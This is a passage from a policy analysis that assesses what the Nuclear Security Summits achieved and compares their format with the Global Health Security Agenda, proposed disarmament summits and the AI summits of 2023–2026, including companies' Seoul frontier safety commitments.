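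Either figure is tiny beside the world's stock of almost 1,900 tonnes. The United States alone reduced its HEU from 740 tonnes in 1996 to 586 tonnes in 2013, according to data it released at the last summit. A European official who attended told Davenport that clearing countries of civil material was significant but "just a drop in the bucket" compared with military stocks.

However, tonnage is a poor measure of the danger of theft. Emptying a small store at a research centre removes a possible target, while taking a hundred tonnes from a huge stockpile still leaves enough for thousands of bombs. For preventing theft, the ten countries therefore matter more than the three or four tonnes.

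Other work made the remaining material harder to steal or smuggle. Tobey reports that 32 buildings holding weapons-usable material got better physical protection during the summit years, and that 328 border crossings got radiation detectors. Kutchesfahani and colleagues count more than twenty new training centres, besides the new laws and regulations in more than thirty countries. About 28 countries, including China, France, Japan and the United States, hosted or requested peer reviews.

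Only some of these figures describe protection at a particular site. A new law helps if a regulator enforces it, and a training centre helps if its graduates guard or manage nuclear material. The 32 buildings are the most direct evidence of better protection, but the total does not show how weak their security was before or how well staff have maintained the equipment since.

### Comparison with the years before 2010

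The United States had been doing the same kinds of work for almost two decades when the summits began. The table compares Tobey's figures for the earlier programmes with his figures for the summit years.

| Work | Before the summits | Around the summit years |
|---|---|---|
| Research reactors converted from HEU fuel | 18 in the five years before 2009 | 9 from 2009 to 2014 |
| Material moved to secure storage | nearly 2 tonnes by the end of 2008 | over 3 tonnes |
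| Physical protection improved | 148 Russian storage sites by the end of 2008 | 32 buildings |
| Border crossings given radiation detectors | about 320, all in Russia, by the end of 2008 | 328 |

Reactor conversions fell by half, even though leaders endorsed conversion at every summit and 74 civil research reactors still used HEU in 2016. Tobey points out that operators closed more reactors in the later period, mainly in Russia, and that some of the remaining reactors could not convert for technical reasons. Engineers had also started with the easier reactors. The fall does not show that the summits slowed the work, but they evidently could not speed it up enough to make up for the harder cases.

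The removals are harder to compare because Tobey does not say when removal of the earlier two tonnes began. If it was all removed after 2004, when the American programme for removing civil HEU started, the rate was about 0.4 tonnes a year, compared with roughly 0.5 during the summits. If some was removed in the 1990s, the increase was larger.

Upgrades to storage sites dropped sharply, even allowing for sites that contain several buildings. Much of the work in Russia, the largest job, was finished before Obama took office. The United States and Russia had done it through a bilateral agreement and with a great deal of American money, without a summit of fifty leaders. Tobey, a former Bush official, is in effect comparing his successors' record with his own, though he also calls the summits' achievements substantial.

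So the summit years stand out mainly for the number of countries that gave up their material, which is also the step where a leader's decision matters most. But the summits were not the only new influence. Removing HEU can take years of negotiation and engineering, and the programme begun in 2004 would probably have removed it from several countries after 2010 even without the summits.

American budgets show little sign that the summits secured lasting support at home. Obama proposed a 24 percent cut in 2016, and Tobey notes that it was not his first substantial one, even though in The Hague two years earlier Obama had told the other leaders "not to relax, but rather accelerate our efforts" before the final summit. Two American foundations, the Carnegie Corporation and the MacArthur Foundation, promised up to $25 million for nuclear security around the time of the last summit, but that could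 not replace a government programme costing hundreds of millions a year.

### Who ratified the Amendment

The 2005 Amendment to the physical protection convention took effect on 8 May 2016. Holgate credits the visibility the summits gave it and writes that ratifications quadrupled after 2009. Kutchesfahani and colleagues describe a fivefold increase. The final total was 102, so by these estimates 20 to 25 states had ratified by 2009, about five or six a year. The pace then roughly doubled, to about twelve a year.

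Ratification would probably have sped up somewhat without any summit, because parliaments often need several years to change national law before they can ratify a treaty. Holgate also reports that membership of the nuclear terrorism convention more than tripled over the summit period. That convention also dates from 2005, so both treaties would have been gaining members as governments finished their legal work.

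The Amendment reached the required number of ratifications a week after the last summit ended. Davenport reports that the 102nd ratification came from Nicaragua on 8 April 2016, though Obama had already announced the success on 1 April. Nicaragua had never been invited to a summit. Kees Nederlof, in his essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues, mistakenly dates the achievement to the eve of the last summit and considers the timing a clear sign of the summits' influence.

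The summit states also could not have brought the Amendment into force alone. There were only 53 of them, so at least 49 of the 102 ratifications came from other countries. By 2018, according to Nederlof's figures, 116 states had ratified, including all but six of the summit participants.

| Group | Ratified by 2018 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Summit participants | 47 of 53 | 89 percent |
| Other parties to the original Convention | 69 of 103 to 109 | 63 to 67 percent |
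| All UN members outside the summits | 69 of 140 | 49 percent |

The middle row gives a range because some of the six summit states that had not ratified may not have belonged to the original Convention either. In every comparison, summit participants were clearly more likely to have ratified. Pressure from the summits could explain this, but so could the choice of participants. The guest list favoured states with nuclear programmes, and a state with reactors and HEU has more use for rules on protecting them than a state with neither.

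Neakrase thinks the summits also sped up ratification by countries that did not attend. American diplomats could cite the leaders' repeated calls for ratification when approaching other governments. But Nederlof also mentions years of international seminars and discussions with IAEA members, which were open to countries left out of the summits. The number of ratifications doesn't show how much each contributed.

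Once the Amendment was in force, ratifications slowed to about half the earlier rate, with fourteen more states ratifying in the next two years or so. By September 2026, 47 countries still had not ratified, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *2026 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2026). One possible reason for the slowdown is that the summits had ended. Another is that governments no longer had a threshold to reach, and many of the remaining states had little nuclear material to protect.

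### Did the deadlines make a difference?

The organisers claimed that an approaching summit got stalled projects approved, but they never claimed to have started most of these projects. The best-documented case of such an approval is Ukraine, which decided days before the first summit to give up its highly enriched uranium.

Ratifications provide similar evidence. Davenport reports that Azerbaijan, New Zealand and Pakistan ratified the Amendment in the weeks before the 2016 summit, although they could have done so since 2005. On average, fewer than four summit participants a year had ratified it, so three in a few weeks is hard to attribute to chance.

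A summit deadline can bring forward a decision that a government would have made anyway. Pakistan, for example, might have ratified in 2017 without one. A deadline can also cause delay, since a government with something to announce in the autumn has a reason to wait for a summit in the spring. But timing matters for dangerous material. If the removal from Sevastopol had been planned for 2015, Russian forces would already have taken the city.

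To estimate the summits' effect properly, a researcher would need to know when each country, invited or not, ratified the treaties, changed its laws, requested a peer review and shipped out material, starting well before 2010. The researcher could then compare participants with uninvited countries that had similar nuclear programmes. If the summits worked, participants should have kept pace with the other countries before the invitations and moved faster than them afterwards.

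Some of the organisers' choices about whom to invite would make this comparison easier. Hungary and Romania joined in 2012, while Bulgaria, which also had nuclear power, was not invited. One could check whether Hungary and Romania then did more than Bulgaria. HEU left Hungary in November 2013, a few months before the summit in The Hague. But Uzbekistan gave up its HEU without an invitation, so a single shipment is weak evidence that the summits made a difference. A convincing result would need many pairs of similar countries, one invited and one not.

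The dates would also show whether activity rose before each summit and dropped afterwards. A drop as large as the rise would suggest that governments had only made their decisions sooner. The researcher would also have to identify projects that had money and signed contracts by 2009, because these might well have finished on time without a summit. Governments have published many of the dates, but the history of a stalled shipment is usually in diplomatic files.

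Tobey makes the broader claim that the summits broke through officials' complacency, which he considers the greatest threat to nuclear security. Preparing their leaders for a summit probably did make people in some fifty governments think about nuclear security. But Tobey also cites a survey by Matthew Bunn and Eben Harrell in which security officials in many countries still considered nuclear theft or sabotage implausible. This preparation may have influenced ministers more than it influenced the people who run nuclear sites.

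### Results of the NTI Index since 2012

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) has rated countries' nuclear security since 2012, and its index is the closest thing to a regular public measurement. *The NTI Nuclear Security Index* now covers 175 countries and Taiwan. It assesses how well they protect weapons-usable material from theft and nuclear facilities from sabotage, and how much they support international efforts. A separate assessment covers radioactive sources. NTI develops the index with Economist Enterprise, a research business, using only public information.

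The scores mostly reflect rules and circumstances. Researchers can find out whether a country requires background checks on staff, but not how carefully a particular plant carries them out. The scores also include a country's "risk environment", such as political instability and the activity of armed groups. A score can therefore fall because a country becomes more dangerous, even if its nuclear sites keep the same fences and guards.

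The index began two years after the first summit, so it cannot show whether that summit changed the existing trend. It is more useful for following what happened after 2016. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (2020) edition found that improvement had already slowed, but it also found large gains in Pakistan, which had adopted new regulations on physical protection and cyber security and stronger measures against insider threats. These gains are difficult to credit to the summits' joint pledges, because Pakistan had signed few of them. The summits could still have contributed indirectly, since new regulations take years to write.

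The median score for countries with weapons-usable material fell by 2.5 points out of 100 in 2023, which the Nuclear Threat Initiative describes as the first decrease in the index's history. Eight countries had enlarged their stocks over the previous three years: France, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United Kingdom. Risk environments had worsened in 12 of the 22 countries, compared with five in the 2020 edition.

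Governments had also become less willing to reassure one another. Countries earn credit in the index for steps such as publishing information and inviting peer reviews, and 11 of the 22 countries scored lower on this measure than in 2020. Only Belarus and the United Kingdom improved, both by hosting reviews. In a 2018 essay for Kutchesfahani and colleagues, Holgate wrote that the summits had begun to weaken the idea that nuclear security was purely a country's own affair. If so, the change did not last in half of the countries where it mattered most. The pandemic may explain some of the decline, since it made visits by foreign experts harder to arrange.

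The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *The 2023 NTI Nuclear Security Index* (2023) also reported that stocks of civil HEU were still falling gradually and that the norm against using HEU in civil facilities was growing stronger. Countries had made significant improvements since the first edition, and the fall of 2.5 points reversed part of this progress.

Civil plutonium stocks, however, had grown rapidly because some countries continued to separate plutonium from spent fuel. The estimated world total, civil and military, rose by about 60 tonnes between the end of the summits and the start of 2025. Even allowing for errors in the estimates, that increase is many times larger than all the material removed during the summits. The removals still mattered because they left fewer countries with HEU to target. But the summits had done little to limit new production, and the countries adding to their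 plutonium were breaking no summit promise.

### The September 2026 edition

The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) published the latest edition of its Nuclear Security Index on 15 September 2026. NTI found a dramatic deterioration in security in the United States and Russia, whose stocks make up 79 percent of all weapons-usable material. It attributes Russia's lower score mainly to the country's suspension of international cooperation and its production of more material. The United States has also suspended cooperation, but its score fell mostly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civil nuclear facilities, became less independent. The American decline was the largest for any country between two editions.

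The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* reports, for example, that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission voted to let plant managers and their staff run the security exercises at their own sites while its inspectors only watch. Plants running their own exercises have an obvious reason to make them easy. The organisation, a critic of the nuclear industry, compares the result to a professional wrestling match.

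The commission oversees civil sites, but most American weapons-usable material belongs to military programmes. The record American fall is therefore evidence of weaker civil regulation and shows little about how well weapons stores are guarded. Still, the United States was now weakening its own regulator after pressing other governments to strengthen theirs.

Elsewhere, progress was mostly slow or stalled. NTI found no further improvement in the regulators and technical institutions that maintain nuclear security. HEU stocks were rising in several countries, although the world total was slowly shrinking. Most governments that had promised to secure radioactive sources had not written the promise into national law.

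The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *5 Data Points You Should Know from the 2026 NTI Index* (2026) gives figures for the 50 countries and areas that have weapons-usable material or nuclear facilities.

| Requirement or practice | Countries and areas, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Joint exercises between a site's guards and outside forces | 33 |
| Such exercises every year | 21 |
| Staff must report suspicious behaviour | 26 |
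| Cyber security assessments every year | 12 |

Joint exercises matter because a site's own guards may have to hold off attackers until police or soldiers arrive. More countries began requiring them in the late 2010s and early 2020s, so some improvement continued for years after the last summit. But no country has added the requirement since 2023, and France, which depends heavily on nuclear power, still lacks it.

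Almost half of the countries in the table still do not require staff to report a colleague's suspicious behaviour, even though NTI says that employees, contractors or guards have played a part in nearly all documented cases of nuclear theft or sabotage. In 2014 someone sabotaged the Doel nuclear power plant in Belgium, shutting down a reactor and causing about €30 million in damage. After seven years, investigators concluded that an insider was responsible but did not have enough evidence to charge anyone. Belgium and the United States now lead international work on insider threats, and Neakrase reports that a conference on the subject in March 2024 attracted participants from more than 50 countries.

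The low number for cyber security also shows how little a summit pledge could require. The 2016 joint statement on the subject called for adequate security of plants' control systems and included plans for workshops, but a government could support it without ordering yearly checks. NTI now considers yearly checks the bare minimum because attackers are using AI.

Protection that was good enough in 2016 may also be less effective against newer threats. Roecker describes Ethan Melzer, an American soldier and member of an extremist group, who in 2020 planned an attack on his own unit as it was about to deploy to a base in Turkey that reportedly stores American nuclear weapons. Melzer sent other extremists classified details, including how many people guarded the base and how they were armed. He had joined the army to advance the group's aims, so a check for employees who become radicalised on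 the job might have missed him.

War has created another danger. Neakrase notes that Iran reportedly moved its stock of about 400 kilograms of HEU before the attacks on its nuclear facilities in 2025. Material is easier to steal during transport, and the new location might be less secure than the old one. The stock equals more than a tenth of everything governments removed during the summits. The organisers had deliberately left Iran out, and its stock illustrates how quickly one government outside the process could add to the danger.

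NTI does see progress in a group of 12 countries, including established leaders in nuclear security and newcomers. They have continued to improve protection at home, helped other governments and worked more closely with international organisations. Their example suggests that improvement does not depend entirely on Washington or on regular summits. They will soon have a chance to influence the rules for everyone else, because the IAEA is revising its main guidance on protecting nuclear material for the first time since 2011.

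## Attempts to reuse the format for health and disarmament

During the nuclear summits, some of the officials who ran them used parts of the method to prepare countries for epidemics. The Arms Control Association later proposed using it to reduce the danger from nuclear arsenals. Joan Rohlfing of NTI, in an essay published by the policy institute CIRSD, wrote that the summit model could have "far-reaching applications well beyond nuclear security". *Gift Baskets for South Asia* (Jamil and Goyette, 2022) calls the approach the new standard for international cooperation and applies it to nuclear risks between India and Pakistan. The health effort is the better test so far because governments have carried it out.

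### From Prague to "bio-Prague"

The Global Health Security Agenda is a partnership that helps countries prevent, detect and respond to infectious disease outbreaks. *How to build a global health security movement* (Igoe, 2020) traces it to Obama's 2009 speech in Prague. American officials wanted an equally short statement of aims for biological threats, which they called "bio-Prague". Holgate, who was also preparing the nuclear summits, led the work with Gayle Smith, who handled development policy at the National Security Council. They had to bring together health workers and security officials, who distrusted each other. Health workers had good reason to be wary, because the CIA had used a fake vaccination campaign to gather information about Osama bin Laden, which led to killings of health workers in Pakistan.

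Unlike nuclear security, health already had detailed binding rules. The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, oblige 196 countries to be able to detect, report and contain dangerous diseases. But *Joint External Evaluation* (Bell, Tappero and colleagues, 2017) reports that most countries neither met the requirements by the mid-2012 deadline nor submitted the required annual progress reports. Even after two extensions, only a third of countries said in 2016 that they complied.

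Holgate and her colleagues therefore went through the regulations and looked for a visible sign that a country met each one. Her favourite was a government's ability to assemble its emergency operations centre within two hours. She told Igoe that a few minutes either way did not matter, because a country that could gather the right people clearly had a plan.

### Action packages

The Global Health Security Agenda began in February 2014. Igoe counts 29 initial partner countries, Bell and colleagues count 26, and the partnership lists 14 founding members, probably because each uses a different definition. At meetings in Helsinki and Jakarta that year, governments worked out eleven "action packages" on subjects such as immunisation, drug-resistant infections, laboratories and disease surveillance. The White House then invited ministers and senior officials from 44 countries to Washington in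 September (White House, 2014). Governments announced more than 100 new commitments there, according to the White House's *Statement by the Chair of Global Health Security Agenda*.

According to the Global Health Security Agenda's guide, each package had a five-year target, an indicator for measuring progress, a list of actions and the commitments countries had already made. A government could lead a package, share the lead or take part, and it could promise to improve its own system or help others. By the end of the September meeting, 39 countries had agreed to contribute to at least one package.

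Egel regards action packages as gift baskets under another name, although every action package had an indicator and many gift baskets contained nothing measurable. Any country that supported the Agenda could also join a package from the start, and foundations, development banks and charities could contribute. Ministers did most of the public work, though Obama raised the subject with other leaders. Beth Cameron, who worked on the Agenda at the White House, thinks this gave health ministers more influence in their own governments.

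The Global Health Security Agenda now has more than 70 member countries, as well as companies and non-governmental organisations. Matchett presents its open membership as an alternative to the nuclear summits' selective invitations, although she calls the Agenda the Global Health Security Initiative, which is the name of an older and smaller group. The Agenda's growth fits her argument that open membership prevents resentment. But poorer countries could also hope for money and technical help, and health had no dispute as bitter as the one over nuclear disarmament.

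### Evaluation by outsiders

In September 2014, the Agenda's steering group called for an independent system to monitor progress, something the nuclear summits never had. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) led the design with help from Finland and experts from several other countries. They drew on existing assessments, including one the IAEA used for safety. Georgia, Peru, Portugal, Uganda, Ukraine and the United Kingdom volunteered for trials and agreed to publish the results.

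The World Health Organization (WHO) at first doubted that its members would accept outside evaluation, but Ebola soon showed why they needed it. In 2015, as the disease threatened to spread beyond Guinea, Liberia and Sierra Leone, WHO's regional offices sent teams to check how well other countries could handle a case. Bell and colleagues compare what governments in the Eastern Mediterranean region had reported with what the teams found.

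| Preparation | Countries that reported having it | Countries where the teams found it |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency plans at points of entry | 84 percent | 30 percent |
| A committee linking the relevant ministries | 100 percent | 25 percent |

The teams' Ebola checklist differed from the annual questionnaire, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the results cast doubt on any system that relies on governments to assess themselves, as the nuclear summits did. Davenport writes that open sources confirmed that the nuclear progress reports were honest, but such sources reveal little about how well a site's guards do their work.

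In February 2016, WHO and its partners combined the Agenda's assessment with WHO's own and approved the Joint External Evaluation, which covers 19 areas. A country applies to WHO for an evaluation and first scores itself. A team of about eight to twelve foreign experts then spends a week discussing the scores with national officials and visiting facilities. The two sides agree on final scores and three to five priorities in each area, and WHO publishes the report. Because the hosts help decide the scores, this is closer to a peer review than an inspection. Countries had completed 52 evaluations by July 2017 and about 100 by May 2020.

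This was easier than it would have been in nuclear security because the regulations gave evaluators a common standard, and because a published weakness in a laboratory is usually less useful to an attacker than one in a reactor's defences. Countries also had a reason to reveal their gaps, since donors were supposed to help fill them.

### Results and Covid-19

The CDC reported after five years that all 17 countries it supported had improved, 15 of them in at least four technical areas. But the CDC was judging its own programme, and it compared each country only with that country's earlier condition, so the figures do not show how much the countries would have improved without American help.

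The Global Health Security Agenda also set a global target of more than 100 countries with "demonstrated capacity" in at least five areas of the external evaluation by 2024, according to HHS, the US health department. It counted 32 such countries in 2017 and 58 in 2023, so it would have needed to add more than 40 in one year after adding 26 in six. The target was also undemanding, because a country could meet it and still be weak in most of the 19 areas.

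The main shortage was money. The organisers had expected donors and companies to pay for improvements once the evaluations identified what was missing, but most people involved told Igoe that this had not fully happened. Carolyn Reynolds, who co-founded a campaign group for pandemic preparedness, attributed this to a lack of political advocacy for the subject, which technical experts had largely kept to themselves.

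Shortly before the Covid-19 pandemic, the Global Health Security Index, a separate rating of 195 countries that grew out of this work, found that none was fully prepared. Igoe wrote in May 2020 that South Korea had performed about as well as its assessments suggested, while the United States and some others had done much worse. Officials who had created the Agenda argued that it had correctly identified the gaps and that governments had failed to fill them.

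That defence is convenient for the people who designed the system, and they offered it only a few months into the pandemic. It is plausible for poor countries that learned what they needed and never received the money, but less so for the United States, which had started the Agenda and was not short of money or expertise. Cameron, one of the officials behind the Agenda, pointed to political leadership, which scores for laboratories or emergency plans do not measure. Donald Trump's administration had disbanded the White House office responsible for pandemic preparedness before Covid-19 appeared.

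The founders of the Global Health Security Agenda planned for it to last five years, but more than 100 organisations and companies campaigned to continue it beyond 2019, as NTI's *Biosecurity Imperative* describes. In Kampala in 2017, members agreed to a first five-year extension (Global Health Security Agenda, 2018). The steering group met on four days in May 2020 to discuss the Agenda's contribution to the pandemic response, according to HHS's *Joint Statement of the Global Health Security Agenda Steering Group* (2020). In 2022, members extended the Agenda again, to the end of 2028.

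The Global Health Security Agenda, run mainly by ministers and officials, was easier to keep going than a series of summits that required some fifty leaders to travel. It also kept some of the discipline that the nuclear process lost after 2016. Its *Commitments to Deliver Change* asks members for specific new commitments every year, on a standard form that the steering group reviews before publication, though members may choose not to submit any.

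The Global Health Security Agenda shows signs of decline, however. In August 2026, the latest news on its home page was a newsletter from September 2023. Think Global Health's *Reforming Health Multilateralism and Africa's Emergence as a Global Health Leader* (2026) reports that the United States withdrew in January 2026 from WHO, which runs the external evaluations. The new US health strategy favours agreements with individual countries. According to KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review*, American global health programmes have been disrupted and some have ended.

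Preparedness has continued to improve in Africa. NTI's *The Africa Health Security Index* (2026) found that scores had risen in 52 of 54 countries since 2021. The index does not separate the Agenda's members from other countries, and Covid-19 gave every government a reason to invest in preparedness.

### The plan for disarmament summits

The format would be much harder to use for disarmament. The Arms Control Association has promoted the idea since 2015, and Davenport set out a detailed plan for it in 2024. She thinks existing negotiations fail partly because they include the wrong countries, need everyone's consent and rarely involve leaders. The 65-member Conference on Disarmament in Geneva has not negotiated a nuclear treaty since 1996, and Pakistan has repeatedly blocked its agenda single-handedly.

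Her plan calls for three summits at intervals of two to three years, with officials meeting in between. Ideally, all nine nuclear-armed states would attend, along with allies that rely on American nuclear protection and representatives of the regions that have banned nuclear weapons. North Korea's invitation could depend on its stopping nuclear and missile tests. Because Russia might obstruct the talks, the other states could agree on a communiqué first and invite Russia only if it endorsed the text.

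Davenport would change two features of the nuclear security summits that had caused resentment. A respected non-nuclear state, a group of such states or the UN Secretary-General would convene the meetings instead of the United States, because China or Russia could use American leadership as an excuse to stay away. Participants would also have to keep uninvited governments informed and open some joint projects to them.

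The communiqué would set out broad principles, such as the statement by Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It could also include modest goals and agreed actions, but national commitments and gift baskets would cover the more ambitious steps. Governments would report on both at the next summit, preferably on a common form.

The summits would remain separate from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which the five recognised nuclear-weapon states promise to pursue disarmament. Separation would make it easier to include India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the treaty, and might keep old disputes over the treaty out of the discussions. Russia alone had blocked the final document of the treaty's 2022 review conference. The summits would still borrow principles that the treaty's members had already accepted, and members could report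 their progress at later review conferences.

### Would a nuclear-armed state act first?

A country benefits from guarding its uranium better even if its neighbours do nothing, but it may feel less safe if it gives up warheads while its rivals keep theirs. Governments have therefore usually bargained over cuts. In 2013, Russia rejected an American proposal for both countries to cut their deployed strategic warheads from 1,550 each to about 1,000, and both have modernised their forces since. Since Russia would not accept matching cuts, it seems unlikely that either country would volunteer cuts of its own at a summit.

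Davenport does not answer this objection directly, but her agenda partly avoids it because many of the steps she suggests do not reduce arsenals. The table sorts some of these steps by what a nuclear-armed state would risk if it took them and its rivals did not.

| Suggested step | Risk of acting alone |
|---|---|
| Clean up old test sites and compensate people harmed by testing | Cost only |
| Pay for research on verifying disarmament | Cost only |
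| Promise that only humans, never an AI system, can authorise nuclear use | Little, if the state already intends to keep humans in control |
| Publish the number of warheads | Some loss of secrecy |
| Freeze the number of warheads | Falling behind a rival that keeps building |
| Give up certain nuclear-capable cruise missiles | Losing a weapon that a rival keeps |

For the harder steps, she relies on pressure from other leaders. She argues that an American freeze, even without a Russian one, would show that larger arsenals are unnecessary and push Russia to respond. Several states could also give up the same type of missile together, which would avoid arguments about the very different sizes of their arsenals.

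This answer is good for the first few rows but weak for the last two. Peer pressure may have helped persuade China and India to accept IAEA guidance in 2016, but neither had to give a rival a military advantage. China had about 500 warheads when Davenport wrote, while Russia and the United States had roughly 4,000 each, so a general freeze would have held China at about an eighth of either country's total. Rivals would also want proof that others were keeping their promises, and Davenport considers it highly unlikely that states would agree at the outset to check one another's warhead declarations.

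Davenport herself writes that small diplomatic groups do best when cumbersome procedures are the obstacle, and less well when their members bring existing divisions with them. A summit could get around Pakistan's veto in Geneva, but it would not remove Pakistan's reasons for using it.

The proposed series does not appear to have begun, though the Arms Control Association's *Forging New Pathways for Disarmament Diplomacy* again urges non-nuclear states to start one, with 20 to 30 leaders.

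Most of the evidence about which features of the summits can transfer to another subject therefore comes from the health case. Voluntary joint pledges worked with open membership and without regular summits of leaders, and governments accepted outside evaluation once they had a common standard and some hope of help. But the Agenda was not a fully independent test, because the same president backed both efforts and they shared a chief organiser. Health, like nuclear security, is also a subject on which a country benefits from its own improvements, so the Agenda cannot show whether governments would make similar pledges when a rival could gain from their restraint.

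## The AI summits of 2023–2026 compared with the nuclear series

The AI summits had different founders from the nuclear and health initiatives, but their hosts used some of the same tools. They brought in national leaders to get quick decisions, issued non-binding declarations and asked for voluntary pledges. The AI and nuclear summits differ in most other ways.

| Feature | Nuclear Security Summits, 2010–2016 | AI summits since 2023 |
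|---|---|---|
| Champion | One American president throughout | Usually the leader of the host country |
| Preparation | Sherpas from every invited state, for 8 to 16 months | Each host's own team, with some help from other hosts |
| Agenda | Theft and smuggling of nuclear and radioactive material | Frontier safety at first, later also growth, access, work and culture |
| Guests | 47 to 53 states, nearly the same each time | 28 countries and the EU at first, about 118 countries by 2026 |
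| Most specific pledges | From states | From companies |
| Reporting | National progress reports from 2012 | One deadline for companies, in February 2025 |
| Planned end | 2016 | None, with hosts lined up until 2028 |
| Institutional heir | Five organisations with action plans, and the Contact Group | None chosen |

### Champions and hosts

Obama championed the nuclear series from beginning to end, with American money and technical help behind him.

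The AI series began with a less powerful champion than the nuclear series did. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that a House of Lords committee suggested in 2018 that Britain host a global summit on the ethical use of AI by the end of 2019. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak hosted one at Bletchley Park in 2023, and by then the main subject was the danger from frontier models. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the American government's direct influence over the AI industry, the EU's power to shape markets and China's economic weight. Even so, Britain got the United States and China to sign the same declaration.

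Sunak lost office about six weeks after the second summit, and the series continued without him. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet et al., 2025) credits the early summits partly to the efforts of British and French leaders, and suggests that letting each host shape its own summit helped secure political commitment. The policy memo was published shortly before the Paris summit of February 2025 and has 30 contributors from universities, research institutes and Google DeepMind. Because its champion changed every year or so, the AI series depended less on one person than the nuclear summits did, but its agenda was harder to keep consistent.

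French President Emmanuel Macron has come closest to Obama's role. After hosting the Paris summit, he invited executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies to lunch with the G7 leaders at Évian in June 2026. In November he gathered signatures for the Paris Call, a joint pledge on frontier AI. His term ends in May 2027, a month before Geneva hosts the next summit.

The United States has the most influence over frontier AI but no longer leads the diplomacy. It spent years persuading reluctant governments in the nuclear series, but on AI other governments have to persuade it. A UN scientific report, summarised by Tanner, Kerry and colleagues in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), puts the US share of computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at about 75 percent and China's at about 15 percent. Euronews' *Trump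 rejette une régulation mondiale de l’IA, Xi veut coopérer* (2026) reports that in November 2026 President Donald Trump rejected global regulation of AI, while Xi Jinping called for cooperation on safety.

### A wider agenda and a longer guest list

The nuclear summits kept to nuclear security for six years and resisted expanding into disarmament, while the AI summits moved away from their first subject within fifteen months. The Bletchley Park summit was about the safety of frontier AI, and the Seoul summit added the benefits of AI. The Paris summit had separate tracks on topics such as the future of work, innovation and culture. India called its 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications lists two priorities for the Geneva summit: using AI for prosperity and progress, and making its use trustworthy and safe.

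Velasco and colleagues attribute the drift to the hosts' freedom to follow their own national priorities. But the hosts also had to please a growing audience. Before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions. In these, Tanner and colleagues report, governments were the only group to give top priority to capacity-building, meaning help with the skills and infrastructure countries need to use AI. Most other groups put safety first. A host who wants more than a hundred governments to attend therefore has good reason to talk about access and growth.

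The nuclear organisers avoided this pressure by choosing their guests, which caused years of resentment at the IAEA. The AI hosts have invited governments more widely, so few can complain that an exclusive group is deciding for them, but the summits now spend less of their time on the systems that prompted the first one. Velasco and colleagues warned before the Paris summit that a very broad agenda would bring in a much larger group of technology companies and could draw the series into disputes such as those over social media.

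The larger AI summits also stopped requiring unanimous agreement. A nuclear communiqué needed every participant's endorsement, but the 2025 Paris summit issued its final statement without the signatures of the United States and Britain. When The Pioneer reported on the New Delhi Declaration of 2026, 81 of about 118 participating countries had endorsed it, and others joined later. No single government can block such a text, but a declaration on AI loses much of its practical value if the government with jurisdiction over the leading companies does not endorse it.

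Velasco and colleagues propose splitting the summits into two tracks. The first would cover governance of the most advanced AI, and membership would depend on criteria such as a country's technical capabilities, expert talent and jurisdiction over leading developers. They suggest 15 countries, including China, India and the United States, plus the EU. Leading companies would also take part, perhaps as observers. The second track would be open to many more countries and discuss how AI can serve the public interest.

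Published criteria would be easier to defend than the American guest list of 2010, but the plan might still cause similar resentment. A government in the second track could discuss the benefits of AI but would have little say over the most dangerous systems, even though an accident or attack involving one could harm its citizens. Letting any country help draft the first track's joint pledges, as the Global Health Security Agenda did with its action packages, would answer part of that objection.

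### Military AI

The AI summits have mostly left military AI aside, as the nuclear summits did with material in weapons programmes. Even the Paris Call of November 2026, which is mainly about dangerous systems, contains no promises about how its signatories' own armed forces use AI. It aims to prevent people from misusing AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to prevent a loss of control over AI.

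Governments discuss that question elsewhere. The Netherlands and South Korea, which had each hosted a nuclear summit, started a series of meetings on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023. Talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres repeated his call for controls on such weapons when he opened the Global Dialogue in July 2026.

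The separation is hard to maintain because governments buy from the same companies that make safety pledges at the summits. Tanner and colleagues report that Trump's June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security orders agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products. The memorandum also calls for the Pentagon to update its directive on autonomous weapons within 90 days. A company could therefore keep its summit pledges on civil uses but lose military business for setting its own limits.

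### What companies promised in Seoul

The most specific pledges of the AI series are the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which companies first made at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the nuclear series, governments made the main pledges, and companies took part through separate industry summits. The twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments come from North America, Europe, the Middle East and Asia. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, as well as three Chinese companies, MiniMax, Zhipu.ai and 01.ai.

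The companies promised to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout development, including before release. Each agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and to explain what it would do if a model reached them. If a company could not keep the risk below the threshold, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". The companies also agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025.

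This was more precise than most nuclear gift baskets because it named the companies, the action and a date. But each company sets its own thresholds, much as each government chose its own house gifts. Nobody has to approve a threshold or confirm that a model is still below it.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) reports that twelve of the twenty signatories had published such frameworks by December 2025. That is 60 percent, ten months after the deadline. The eight that had not published one included all three Chinese signatories. Governments had carried out about the same share of their nuclear pledges one year after the first summit, and about 80 percent shortly before the second. The Seoul figure is less impressive than it looks, because publishing a document is easier than removing uranium or changing a law.

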